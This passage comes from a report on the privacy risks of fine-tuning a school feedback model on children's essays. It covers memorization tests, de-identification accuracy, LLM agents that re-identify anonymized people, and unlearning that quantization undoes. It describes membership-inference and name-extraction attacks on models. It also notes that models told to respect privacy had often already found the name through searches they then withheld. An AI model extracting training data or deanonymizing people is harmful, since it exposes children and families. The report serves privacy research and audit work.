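| TRA penalty | 3.52 | 0.16 |
| TRA penalty with LoRA, rank 64 | 3.37 | 0.17 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 per essay | 3.73 | 0.17 |

Ordinary regularization, which developers use to prevent overfitting, reduced leakage only modestly. Dropout barely reduced it, and skipping tokens left most of it in place and made the model slightly worse.

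Differential privacy reduced the measured leakage to about chance level but also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The TRA penalty reduced leakage to a similar level with almost no loss of performance, but it offers no formal guarantee.

Surprisingly, LoRA predicted new essays better than full fine-tuning and removed most of the leakage, so adding the penalty reduced leakage only slightly further. The penalty made a larger difference in the billion-parameter model, where it lowered LoRA's leakage score from 0.27 to 0.17 with nearly the same loss. The researchers repeated few of the billion-parameter runs, so only large differences are reliable.

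LoRA did less well when the researchers trained a billion-parameter model on 20 medical cases. Reducing leakage to 0.24 raised the model's loss from 2.28 with ordinary fine-tuning to 3.11 with LoRA and 2.92 with the TRA penalty. Neither result shows how these methods would perform on essays paired with teachers' comments, so a vendor should test them on its own task.

### Names that appear only in the input

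A vendor might think that training the feedback model to predict only the teacher's comments, and not the essay, keeps a child's name safe.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* tests this idea on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The researchers trained models to write a follow-up plan from the rest of each summary. Names appeared in the input but had no role in the plan. To test memorization, the researchers gave the models the text just before a name and the name's first letter, and counted how often the models completed the name correctly. The table shows the number of correct completions, with the number of different names in brackets.

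| Model and number of parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The untuned models had presumably never seen these private records, so many of their correct answers were probably guesses at common names. The change in correct answers after fine-tuning is therefore more informative than the total. Correct answers increased for all four models with up to 3 billion parameters and decreased for the three larger ones.

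Even the largest increase needs careful interpretation. The one-billion-parameter Llama model went from 25 correct completions before fine-tuning to 91 afterwards, but the correct completions covered only 15 different names each time. When the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points, the average was 46, and results varied widely between runs. Without the first letter as a hint, the model completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards.

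A broader count included names from anywhere in the dataset, even if the model wrote them in the wrong place. This raised the three-billion-parameter Llama model's total without the first-letter hint from 945 to 4,803, and more than doubled the number of different names to 1,236. Training a model only on the output therefore does not reliably prevent it from memorizing names in the input.

A name's frequency in the training data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it, so deleting only the most frequent names would be a poor defence. The type of detail also mattered. Fine-tuning on the real hospital data could make models less likely to produce correct dates and postal codes, perhaps because they no longer defaulted to common ones.

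The defences also worked differently depending on the model's size. In repeated tests of the one-billion-parameter model with the first-letter hint, differential privacy cut correct completions from an average of 46 to 27. It made no useful difference in the corresponding test of the eight-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model further to prefer text with names hidden cut correct completions from 48 to 3, but made its follow-up plans somewhat worse. A developer must first find examples of names to use this method, so it would be harder to apply to family stories. The researchers couldn't test differential privacy for whole patients because their data did not show which records belonged to the same person. A school vendor usually has student accounts, so it would not have this problem.

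### Does LoRA prevent memorization?

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how much models fine-tuned with LoRA reveal about their training data. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying from training data in these models' output. Ran and colleagues could still often tell which records such models had been trained on.

Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and had each model generate 1,000 samples without prompting it with training text. They used a plagiarism detector to look for exact copies, paraphrases and condensed versions of the training text. With full fine-tuning, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half the samples when each paper appeared 20 times in the training set. With LoRA, it found almost none, whatever the model's size or the number of copies.

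These results are compatible because the two papers tested different things. A model may almost never write out an essay unprompted but still predict its text slightly better than that of an essay it was not trained on. A membership test can detect that small difference because the tester supplies the whole text.

Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and LoRA with the same membership test. The test checks whether training raised the probability of the correct token in places where the fine-tuned model still predicted the wrong one. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected 82.6 percent of the training records of a small GPT-2 model after full fine-tuning, but only 1.5 percent after LoRA. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it detected 99.0 percent after full fine-tuning and 17.6 percent after LoRA. LoRA greatly reduced the risk for both models, but more risk remained in the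 larger one.

This test also shows why older reassurances about leakage may be out of date. It detected 66.3 percent of training records from another dataset on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 model, while the best earlier method detected 17.5 percent on the same model. If a vendor's audit found little leakage with an older method, the vendor should repeat the audit with a newer one.

The layers a developer trains also affect how much a model leaks. Wang and Li describe LoRA as adding weights to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Ran and colleagues tried several arrangements on news articles. Their best membership test had an AUC of 0.765 when LoRA covered all the main types of layer in Llama 2, but only about 0.60 when it covered attention layers alone. Thinking Machines recommends using all layers for performance, so the arrangement that learns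 best may leak more.

Longer training can remove much of LoRA's advantage. Ran and colleagues used three epochs for their main results because the models still performed well on new text then. By the tenth epoch, the best AUC approached 1. Dropout reduced the risk without much harm to performance, but only at the unusually high rate of 95 percent, where it lowered the best AUC by as much as 0.154. The student-essay experiment used 10 percent dropout and full fine-tuning, which may explain why dropout did so little there.

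For the invented vendor, LoRA is a sensible default, especially with a low learning rate and few epochs. Using it does not justify calling the children's data anonymous or leaving names in the training data.

### What access each test needs

Most of these tests require more access than a student has through a classroom product. The table applies them to the invented vendor's model.

| Test | What the tester needs |
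|---|---|
| Generating text without a prompt, as Wang and Li did | Direct use of the model, without the product's own instructions |
| Completing a name | The exact text before the name, and the ability to submit it to the model |
| The membership test by Ilić and colleagues | The whole essay, token probabilities from the model, and the base model or a similar public one |
| The membership tests by Ran and colleagues | The whole essay and full copies of the fine-tuned and base models |
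| TRA | The detail and its context, token probabilities, and a second model trained on similar essays |

A classroom tool normally returns only text and may filter out personal details, so a student using it could not run the last three tests. The vendor's engineers could, and so could the model provider that does the training in version B. If the vendor published its adapter online, anyone could download it and run the tests by Ran and colleagues on essays they already had. A model that poses a small risk inside a product can therefore pose a larger one when its file is public.

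Laboratory results can also understate the risk. Prompting a model with the text that precedes a name gives only a rough lower bound on what can be extracted, because more elaborate prompts may recover more. The experiments counted only names, numbers and other marked details, so they would have missed a family story that a classmate could recognize.

None of the five papers tested a commercial school product. Their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers knew what was in the training data, which outside testers of a product usually don't. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not give the essay writers' ages, and younger children may write about their families differently.

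The hypothetical vendor could get more relevant evidence before releasing its model by setting aside all the essays by some of its students, training on the rest, and comparing how the model handles personal details from the two groups. It should test for recognizable events as well as names, both through the finished product and directly on the model.

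## De-identification, re-identification and deletion

A vendor can limit what a model learns about individual children by removing identifying details from their essays before training. US education-records law, California's new training ban and many school contracts are more lenient towards properly de-identified work, so the vendor's obligations depend heavily on how well this is done. If de-identification fails, or if a family later changes its mind, the vendor has to try to remove the child's contribution from the trained model.

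### An essay that names nobody

Suppose a pupil at the Irish school in the invented example writes:

> We moved here in March when Dad took over the lifeboat. I was the only new person in fifth class. My brother and I are meant to take turns with Gran's insulin, but he faints, so it's mostly me.

The essay contains no name, address or school, so a stranger would struggle to identify the child. But everyone in the town knows who runs the lifeboat, and a classmate would remember who arrived in March. A resident or classmate could therefore identify the child and learn about the grandmother's diabetes.

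Holmes, Wang and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect identifiers in *The Cleaned Repository of Annotated Personally Identifiable Information*. A direct identifier, such as an email address or phone number, can identify a person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as an age, employer or nationality, can do so only when combined with other information. The lifeboat essay contains only indirect identifiers.

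Researchers often use "de-identification" to mean removing a fixed list of identifiers. FERPA's standard is stricter because it also covers details that identify a student only in combination. Holmes and colleagues call this "full anonymization" and say that for student writing it is slow and costly and needs human labour. A vendor could therefore process students' essays with good software, truthfully call them de-identified in the researchers' sense, and still not meet the legal standard.

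### How software removes identifiers

The software first has to detect identifiers. Simple rules can find email addresses and phone numbers, which follow fixed patterns. Finding names requires a language model that uses the surrounding text, because "Riemann" might refer to a student or a topic in mathematics. One ready-made detector, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, labels and masks personal details in text.

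Identifiers can also appear where a developer might not look. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) found them in university students' conversations with ChatGPT, mainly in pasted error messages and program output, which sometimes included a student's account name.

The software then masks or replaces each detail. "Aoife helped me" becomes "[NAME] helped me" or "Ciara helped me". Realistic substitutes make it harder to spot real identifiers the software missed. Ji, Shen and colleagues, in *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, describe an earlier experiment in which expert readers looked for these missed identifiers. The readers found only 26.8 percent of them, and 62.8 percent of the details they picked out as real were not.

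Substitution protects less well against people who know the children, since a classmate will recognize a real name among invented ones. It also does not stop a model from learning a name the software missed. When the software replaces something that was not an identifier, it damages the training data. Ji and colleagues give the example of "the Newton method" turning into "the David method".

### Accuracy on student writing

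Recall and precision measure a detector's accuracy. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it finds, so low recall leaves details in the text that could identify children. Precision is the share of its detections that are real identifiers, so low precision means that other text is altered unnecessarily.

Much of the evidence comes from Holmes and colleagues' collection of 22,688 essays from an online course in design thinking. Two people independently marked the identifiers in every essay, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 83 percent of the time, so even human readers find the task difficult. About 31 percent of the essays contained at least one identifier.

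The researchers collected essays only from people aged 18 or over. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the same essays in their memorization experiments, so those results are also about adults' writing.

The collection was used in a public competition in early 2024 that drew more than 2,000 teams, according to *Scrubbing Personally Identifiable Information From Large-Scale Datasets* (King and Holmes, 2024). Entries were ranked by F5, which combines recall and precision but gives recall far more weight, according to Wang, Stith and Vassilev, who also worked on the data. The results tracker clist.by lists the fourth-placed entry at 0.97. The developer galliard7 reports finishing 121st with 0.956, so many teams had reached a similar level.

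Later tests on the same essays show how much the choice of tool matters. Ji and colleagues compared Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, with a commercial Microsoft service and with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that they fine-tuned for the task. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system for tutoring conversations with schoolchildren. Two small models and a set of rules first flag everything that might identify someone, and a larger model then decides what to remove.

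| System | Text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, better version | Adults' essays | 83.7% | 20.9% |
| Azure AI Language | Adults' essays | 92.1% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Adults' essays | 95.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a second model checking detections | Adults' essays | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| Two-stage system | Short school tutoring chats | 97.8% | 92.6% |
| Two-stage system | Long school tutoring sessions | 97.7% | 95.2% |
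| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions only | Long school tutoring sessions | 38.9% | 98.4% |

The tutoring results look better partly because Zhang and colleagues counted a partly detected name as found, whereas Ji and colleagues required an exact match. Also, nearly all the identifiers in the tutoring sessions were names, which are easier to define than the details in a personal essay.

The last row of the table shows the risk of simply asking a powerful chatbot to remove personal details. Gemini rarely flagged anything wrongly but missed most of the identifiers in long sessions. Another language model that Zhang and colleagues tested in this way also did much worse as conversations grew longer. A school vendor using an outside company's model would also have to send the children's names to that company in order to remove them, whereas the two-stage system runs entirely on local computers.

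Children's typing also causes errors in de-identification. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 sessions from which a tutoring platform had already removed identifiers with Presidio. They found 159 names that Presidio had missed. In examples they wrote to illustrate such misses, it caught the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia". About 65 percent of the messages Presidio had altered contained no identifier that needed removing. It had mistaken parts of calculations for driver's license and phone numbers.

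Names that also occur in lessons are even harder to de-identify. Zhang and colleagues assembled 130 conversations containing both real students' names and names from word problems. On the short chats in this set, the two-stage system's recall fell to 89.2 percent. A smaller reviewing model kept recall at 97.4 percent, but only by removing so much that its precision fell to 41 percent.

The tutoring figures also rest on less evidence than they seem to. The 97.7 percent reported for the UPchieve transcripts comes from a test set with the same number of transcripts and tokens as the long sessions Zhang and colleagues used, so the two are almost certainly the same data. Those sessions average about 5,100 tokens, while the transcripts Kizilcec and colleagues published average 389, so recall on the published transcripts could be higher or lower.

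### What 97 percent recall leaves behind

Suppose the invented vendor's 20,000 essays contain 5,000 names and its software has a recall of 97 percent. The number left in the text is:

5,000 × (1 − 0.97) = 150

Removing 95.9 percent of the names, the best result on the adults' essays, would leave about 205. Removing 99 percent would still leave 50. The vendor would have to read all 20,000 essays to find the remaining names.

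Recall counts mentions of names, and a child's name may appear more than once. At 97 percent recall, if the software misses each mention independently, a child whose name appears ten times has a 26 percent chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). Real misses probably cluster, because a detector that misses a lower-case or unfamiliar name once is likely to miss it again. Fewer children would then be affected, but each would be more exposed. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research in which standard tools made more errors on African and on Asian or Pacific names. Their own fine-tuned model performed about equally across the groups.

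Low precision also damages the text. If the software found 4,850 of the 5,000 names at 60 percent precision, it would alter about 3,200 things that were not names. A feedback model trained on the result would learn from thousands of sentences that differ from what the children wrote.

None of these figures covers the lifeboat essay. It contains no names, so software that looks only for names would leave it unchanged and still get a perfect score.

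### Identifying people from what remains

Until recently, working out who wrote an anonymous text took a skilled person hours, which protected most people in practice. In *PIILO* (2023), two reviewers tried to recover students' identities from text that software had altered, and did worse than chance. Language models with web search have since made such attempts easy.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested re-identification on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and links. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It identified 226 of the 338, or 67 percent, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

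Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were unusually easy to find because they had made no effort to hide. The researchers also tried the agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

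Less distinctive text gave much weaker results. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to link the same people's accounts across film discussion groups on Reddit. When they required 99 percent of the method's matches to be correct, it found only 2.8 percent of all true matches. The method used writing style along with interests and personal facts, so the experiment does not show how well style alone can identify someone.

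Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a larger test with known answers. They took 822 people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, collected facts from web pages the people had linked to, and had a language model write a fictional interview with each one. After removing names and other direct identifiers, they asked AI models to identify the interviewees. The best models identified 47 to 48 percent correctly. Three models identified 15 to 28 percent without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

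Several common defences against re-identification did poorly. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee, and masked the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3 percent of them. Replacing identifying facts with false ones halved average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling models to respect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, but in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

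Wen and Li's high success rates depend on their subjects having a public presence. In 1,250 real interviews with a wider range of workers, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent.

None of these experiments used children's work. Sparks reported in Education Week in September 2026 that no re-identification research had been done with student data, and Wen and Li's study, published the following month, was also about adults. The test in *PIILO* used student text, but it involved two human readers and no AI search.

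The success rates probably overstate how easily a stranger could identify a nine-year-old from an essay, because few nine-year-olds have a professional profile to match it against. But the people most likely to recognize a child already know the family and do not need the web. A vendor's collection also holds ten essays by each student, and someone can combine details from those essays and from teachers' uploads to identify the child. For example, the holiday essay that Sparks imagines becomes easier to trace alongside one teacher's notes on a dyslexia reading group and another's request for help writing to a child whose parents decided to divorce after the same trip. Children also acquire a public record as they grow up, so an essay that is anonymous today may be easier to trace in ten years.

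### Synthetic essays

A vendor might avoid these risks by training on synthetic essays that no child wrote. NVIDIA's *Nemotron PII* describes filling templates with invented personal details and having language models turn them into natural text, which the company used to train a detector. Zhou and colleagues started from real tutoring sessions and had a model fill the gaps left by removed details. A vendor could also show a model real essays and ask it for imitations.

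Whether synthetic text can expose a child depends on what data the model received. A model given only a general instruction, such as "write a ten-year-old's story about a storm", cannot reveal the vendor's essays because it never received them. A model asked to rewrite the lifeboat essay might change the wording but keep the lifeboat. A model fine-tuned on the children's essays could reproduce passages it had memorized.

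Wen and Li deliberately built synthetic interviews around facts about real people. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones, scoring 49.3 percent when guessing would give 50 percent, yet AI models could name the person behind nearly half of them. Because the facts were included on purpose, the result does not measure how often synthetic data identifies people by accident. It does show that synthetic data is not necessarily anonymous, which supports the Microsoft standard's ban on making synthetic data from students' work.

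Synthetic text is most clearly useful for training a model on a narrow task. Galliard7, for example, added invented identifiers to the competition's training data because real ones were rare. Its value for a feedback model is less certain. Zhou and colleagues warn that tools developed on synthetic data may fail in real use if the data lacks the errors and ambiguities of real speech and writing. Much of a writing tutor's work is responding to children's mistakes, and a language model asked to imitate those mistakes may produce the ones an adult expects. The vendor could test this by training one model on synthetic essays and another on real ones, then comparing their comments on essays that neither had seen. The test would still need some real essays, but far fewer than 20,000.

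### Removing one student from a trained model

Suppose a parent withdraws consent after the vendor has finished training its model. The vendor first has to find the child's ten essays, which may be impossible if it de-identified them thoroughly and discarded the link to the student's account. If it kept the link, it can honour the request, but European law would usually still treat the essays as personal data. A vendor that promises full anonymity and a right to withdraw later should explain how it can provide both.

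The most reliable way to remove the essays' influence on the model is to retrain, by fine-tuning the base model again on the other 19,990 essays. The new model is not influenced by the deleted essays, although a classmate's essay might still include a story about the child whose essays were deleted.

Retraining sounds expensive but would cost this vendor very little. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. For a one-billion-parameter model that goes through 8 million tokens three times, this gives:

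6 × 1 billion × 24 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷

A modern AI chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would finish the retraining in about six minutes. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would take an hour and cost a few dollars in rented computing. Testing the new model and replacing the old one everywhere would cost more. The vendor must also withdraw the old version, because anyone with both versions could compare the probabilities each gives to the child's writing, much as the TRA measure compares two models.

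Developers of larger models can reduce the amount of retraining by training in separable parts, which is called sharding. The invented vendor could divide its students into 20 groups of 100, train a separate LoRA adapter on each group's essays, and combine the adapters' predictions. To remove one student, it would retrain only the adapter for that student's group, about 5 percent of the work. But it might have to run all 20 adapters for every comment, and each would have learned from only 1,000 essays. In the experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, smaller training sets also tended to increase memorization. Training one adapter per school would be more practical.

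Approximate unlearning tries to make a trained model forget specific data without retraining it from scratch. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* tested the UnDial method on models fine-tuned with LoRA. A developer marks the words the model should forget, lowers the scores the model gives them, and trains it to match its own adjusted predictions. The method needed less computation than differential privacy and remained effective when the researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt, but its success depended on the number and quality of the marked examples.

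The experiment does not show that UnDial can delete a particular person's information. The researchers applied it to one set of names and tested the model on others, so they measured whether the model had become less likely to reveal names in general. A parent would want to know whether their own child's information had been removed. The vendor would also have to keep the child's essays while removing them from the model, and would find a family story harder to mark precisely than a name.

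Unlearned material can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2024 paper, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained about 21 percent of the material that was meant to be removed. This rose to 83 percent when the researchers compressed the models by rounding each weight to four bits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that the rounding undid much of it. A school vendor could accidentally cause this when preparing a model for tablets.

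The table estimates what each method would cost the invented vendor in version A, in which it trains the model itself.

| Method | Computing | Other costs | Is the child's work gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the remaining essays | Minutes to an hour | Records of who wrote what; testing and replacing the model | Yes, from the new model |
| Retrain one of 20 adapters | Seconds to minutes | Up to 20 times the computing for each comment; possibly worse feedback | Yes, if all the child's essays were in one group |
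| Approximate unlearning | Probably minutes | Marking what to forget; attempts to recover it, repeated after compression | Uncertain |

For a model this small, approximate unlearning saves almost nothing and gives the family less assurance than retraining, so the vendor should retrain. It could collect deletion requests and retrain once a month. If a vendor says deletion is technically impossible for a small fine-tuned model, the more likely reason is that it did not keep the necessary records.

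In Version B, if the model provider had fine-tuned a separate model for the vendor, it could retrain just as cheaply. But if it had mixed the essays into the 15 trillion tokens used to train an eight-billion-parameter general model, retraining would take about 500,000 hours on one chip by the same rule of thumb, and cost more than a million dollars. No provider is likely to spend that to remove ten essays, so families need to decide whether to allow this use before the vendor sends the essays.

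## Audits of school products and surveys of families

Families can decide about model training only if they know a vendor plans it. Auditors can check some of what a vendor does with children's data by recording what its app sends over the internet or by scoring its privacy policy. They have found a great deal of sharing with other companies, but neither method can show whether a vendor has trained a model on children's essays. Surveys and consent records give some idea of what families would agree to, although the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

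### Recording what an app sends

To record an app's traffic, an auditor installs it on a "rooted" phone, one modified to give the auditor full control, and routes the phone's traffic through a computer. Apps normally encrypt what they send, so the computer poses as the app's server, decrypts each message and passes it on. In large studies, auditors typically run each app briefly without touching it, then search the traffic for locations and personal identifiers, according to *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026). Nobody enters an essay during such a run, so the test mainly catches tracking that starts by itself.

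The best-known technical study of school products dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments recommended software for learning at home. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, examined 163 products recommended in 49 countries. Its *Explore the data* lists 39 apps, 90 websites and 34 products available as both. The group's *Online Learning Products Enabled Surveillance of Children* (2022) reports that 145 of the products, or 89 percent, watched children or had the capacity to. That figure counts products that could track children, whether or not auditors caught them doing so.

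ZDNet's *Ed tech wrongfully tracked school children during pandemic* reports that 199 outside companies received personal data. Only 35 vendors disclosed in their privacy policies that they would collect data for behavioural advertising. The article uses the study's first totals, 146 products out of 164, which differ slightly from the later ones.

Internet Safety Labs, a US nonprofit that tests software, chose its sample more systematically. It picked 13 schools at random in each state and the District of Columbia, for a total of 663 schools with 455,882 students, according to THE Journal's *96% of School Apps Send Kids’ Personal Data* (2022). It then tested the apps those schools recommended or required. Its *2022 K12 Edtech Safety Benchmark* (2022) reports that 96 percent of the apps shared children's personal information with third parties, 78 percent of the time with businesses connected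 to advertising.

The group's earlier work treated software development kits, ready-made code from other companies, as a sign that an app shares data. LeVasseur, Simpson and Mandavkar (2024) explain in *Measuring Privacy Risks in Mobile Apps at Scale* that the group also wanted to use observed traffic for the 2022 benchmark. Traffic is better evidence because an app can contain a kit and never run it.

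Education Week (2023) noted that the testers could get only the off-the-shelf versions of apps, not the versions that companies supply to schools under contract. Internet Safety Labs estimated that eight in ten of the apps schools recommended were off-the-shelf, so the results still cover most of what students used. They apply less to a product like the invented vendor's, which a district buys under a negotiated agreement.

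### Scoring privacy policies

In a policy audit, researchers read what a company has published and score it against a list of questions. Education Week's *Most Tech Companies Profit Off Student Data, Even If They Say Otherwise* (2023) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media spent a year reviewing the user agreements of some 200 platforms. Many popular products promised not to sell user data. The group's privacy director, Girard Kelly, said this could be true in the narrow sense that a company does not hand over names and birthdays, even if it still makes money from what it learns about users.

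The most useful recent audit for questions about AI is *We'll Fix It Later* (Nair and Greenstadt, 2026), which covers 48 education platforms, 18 of them for US schools. Two coders scored each platform 0, 1 or 2 on each of five topics. On AI, a platform got 0 if it did not mention AI, 1 if it referred generally to personalization, and 2 if it named its AI and addressed training or automated decisions. A third of the platforms got 0 despite having visible AI features, 44 percent got 1, and 23 percent got 2.

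The 23 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of platforms that explain training, because the rubric groups training with automated decisions. The coders also agreed less often about AI statements, giving identical scores 77 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 96 percent for data collection, sharing and children's consent. A parent has little chance of working out what a policy discloses when two trained readers disagree about it.

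A company with a zero may still have rules on AI, because Nair and Greenstadt looked only at pages within one or two clicks of the home page. They also caution that a policy does not prove what happens inside a company. They chose prominent platforms rather than a random sample.

The platforms for US schools did better than the others on children's consent but not on AI disclosure. Nair and Greenstadt attribute this to COPPA and FERPA, which create specific duties on consent but no comparable duties on AI disclosure. If they are right, companies will explain their training practices only when a law or contract requires it, not in response to general concern about privacy.

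Their 12 interviewees, who work in or with education technology, described basic protections such as encryption as common. But they more often described tracking where data came from as desirable, and urgent only after an incident or pressure to comply. Without such records, even a willing vendor could not tell an auditor which essays it had used.

In Britain, *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025) examined fewer products in more depth. AoIR's announcement of the results, published under the same title, lists the five tools: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye. It reports that some of them helped children take part in lessons, but that all five shared children's data in ways that did not comply with the GDPR. This is the researchers' legal judgement, not a regulator's decision, and it concerns sharing data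 rather than training models on it. MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design* describes the team's later test of the same tools against the UK's Children's code.

Auditors also have to know which products a school uses. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (Kelso, Soneji et al., 2026) surveyed 375 US educators who had used software their institution did not provide. About two-thirds worked in schools and the rest in higher education. The educators named 494 different apps, and only 24 of the 375 mentioned security or privacy as a reason for choosing one. The survey does not show how common the practice is, because people who had never used such apps could not take part. But it suggests that an audit of a district's contracts would miss many of the apps where student work ends up.

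### Why traffic cannot reveal training

Suppose an auditor records the network traffic of the hypothetical vendor's app while a child submits an essay. The recording shows the essay going to the vendor's server and comments coming back. It would look the same whether the vendor later deleted the essay or copied it into a training set. In version A, the training happens on the vendor's own computers, and in version B, the essays go to the model provider from the vendor's server rather than from the child's device. Even if an auditor saw an app contact a model provider directly, the provider might only be generating the comments.

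To check for training, an auditor would need access inside the company:

- records of which companies received the essays, and for what purpose
- a list of the files in the training set for each version of the model
- logs of each training run, to compare with those lists
- the fine-tuned model and the base model, with the probabilities they give to each token

The first three kinds of evidence depend on what the vendor wrote down. Nair and Greenstadt propose that, before releasing a feature to students, companies complete a one-page summary of who receives the data and whether anyone keeps it or trains on it. The summary would give a school specific statements to check, but a careless vendor could still leave a dataset out.

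Testing a vendor's models provides independent evidence of whether they were trained on students' essays. A district could prepare for such a test by creating five fictional student accounts and putting a different invented phone number in the essays from each one. For each number, it would also make up 63 similar ones and keep them secret. When the vendor released a new model, an auditor would check how highly the model ranked each planted number among its 64 candidates. If the model had not been trained on the essays, each planted number would have about a 1 in 64 chance of ranking first, and the chance that at least two of the five ranked first would be about 1 in 420.

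Two first places would therefore be strong evidence of training, as long as the auditor tested the model directly, because a finished product might look up the account's old essays. A result no better than chance would prove much less, because the vendor might have removed phone numbers before training, or the model might have learned from the essays without memorizing the numbers. The district would also need a contract that allowed the test and gave the auditor access to token probabilities.

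### What English parents and pupils accepted

The most detailed evidence on how families feel about training AI on schoolwork comes from workshops in England in early 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024), commissioned with the Department for Education, involved 72 parents and 36 pupils aged 11 to 18. Half the parents described themselves as excited about new technology and half as sceptical or worried. Each participant spent four to six hours learning about AI, including its benefits and risks, and discussing when they would be comfortable with pupils' work "being used to optimise the performance of AI tools".

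The government had a stake in what the research found. *What do public attitudes to AI in education teach us about technology* (Tennison, 2024) points out that the government published the research alongside a £4 million plan to build a dataset for education AI.

Participants were more comfortable with training than the legal and ethical disputes might suggest. They had different views on different kinds of material:

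| | Generally acceptable | Unsure | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' work | Classwork, homework | Coursework, artwork, mock exams, exam answers | |
| Pupils' data | Age, gender | Pupil identifiers, special educational needs, health | Name, date of birth |

Most participants accepted the use of anonymous data in almost all cases, but felt strongly that nobody should use data that identified a pupil. If a company needed codes to link a pupil's records, participants wanted the school to keep the codes. Parents of children with special educational needs worried that employers or benefits officials might one day see their children's records.

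The workshops treated schoolwork and personal data as separate, which is reasonable for a maths test, but a personal essay is both. A parent who accepts the use of "homework" but rejects the use of names has not said whether the lifeboat essay may be used, since it identifies the child without naming them.

Participants generally accepted a company using pupils' work to develop other educational tools, but not tools for unrelated purposes. Hardly anyone trusted technology companies to control the data, because they assumed the companies would put profit first. Participants wanted companies to share profits with schools, though they did not expect payment for individual pupils. Many favoured using the money to help schools that could not afford AI tools. Participants might therefore accept the invented vendor's plan to sell its model to other schools if the contributing schools received something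 in return.

Nearly all participants wanted pupils' work to be used only with agreement. Most parents described an opt-in system, even for completely anonymous work, though most participants also indicated they would agree. Parents wanted to decide for children under about 16, while some pupils thought they should have the final say from 13 or 16.

These views depended partly on what the organizers told people. Some pupils feared that a model would copy their work or circulate their bad essays, and were reassured to hear that training does not work that way and that each piece of work would be one among millions. Neither reassurance is accurate enough for a small fine-tuned model. The hypothetical vendor has 20,000 essays, and the memorization experiments show that models can retain details from sets of that size. Parents who knew this might have been less willing, but nobody has yet repeated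 the workshops with that information.

The research is most useful as evidence of the conditions people set once they have had time to think. It had only 108 participants, so it cannot show what share of English families would agree.

### What larger polls asked

American polls have larger samples but less precise questions. The National Parents Union, a US advocacy group, regularly commissions surveys of public-school parents. In its *May 2026 Survey Topline* (2026), 87 percent wanted schools to tell parents if a child's information or assignments would be "shared with AI". In its *February 2026 Survey Topline* (2026), two-thirds thought parents needed more say over the data that education platforms collect. The February respondents came from a non-random online panel, although the pollster weighted the answers to match the population.

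Opposition was clearer in the 2025 PDK poll, a survey of US attitudes to public education. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) reports that nearly seven in ten parents did not support giving AI software access to students' grades, assessment data or other personal information. In the UK, *Parents back unions’ urgent call to make education staff central to AI*, a press release from the teachers' union NEU, gives the results of a Survation poll that asked parents who should have the most influence over AI in education.

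| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Parents Union, May 2026 | 1,527 US parents | Should schools tell parents if assignments or information will be shared with AI? | 87% yes, 7% no |
| National Parents Union, February 2026 | 1,511 US parents | Do parents need more say over data on education platforms? | 67% yes, 24% enough already |
| PDK, reported by Prothero | US parents | Should AI software have access to grades and other personal information? | Nearly 7 in 10 opposed |
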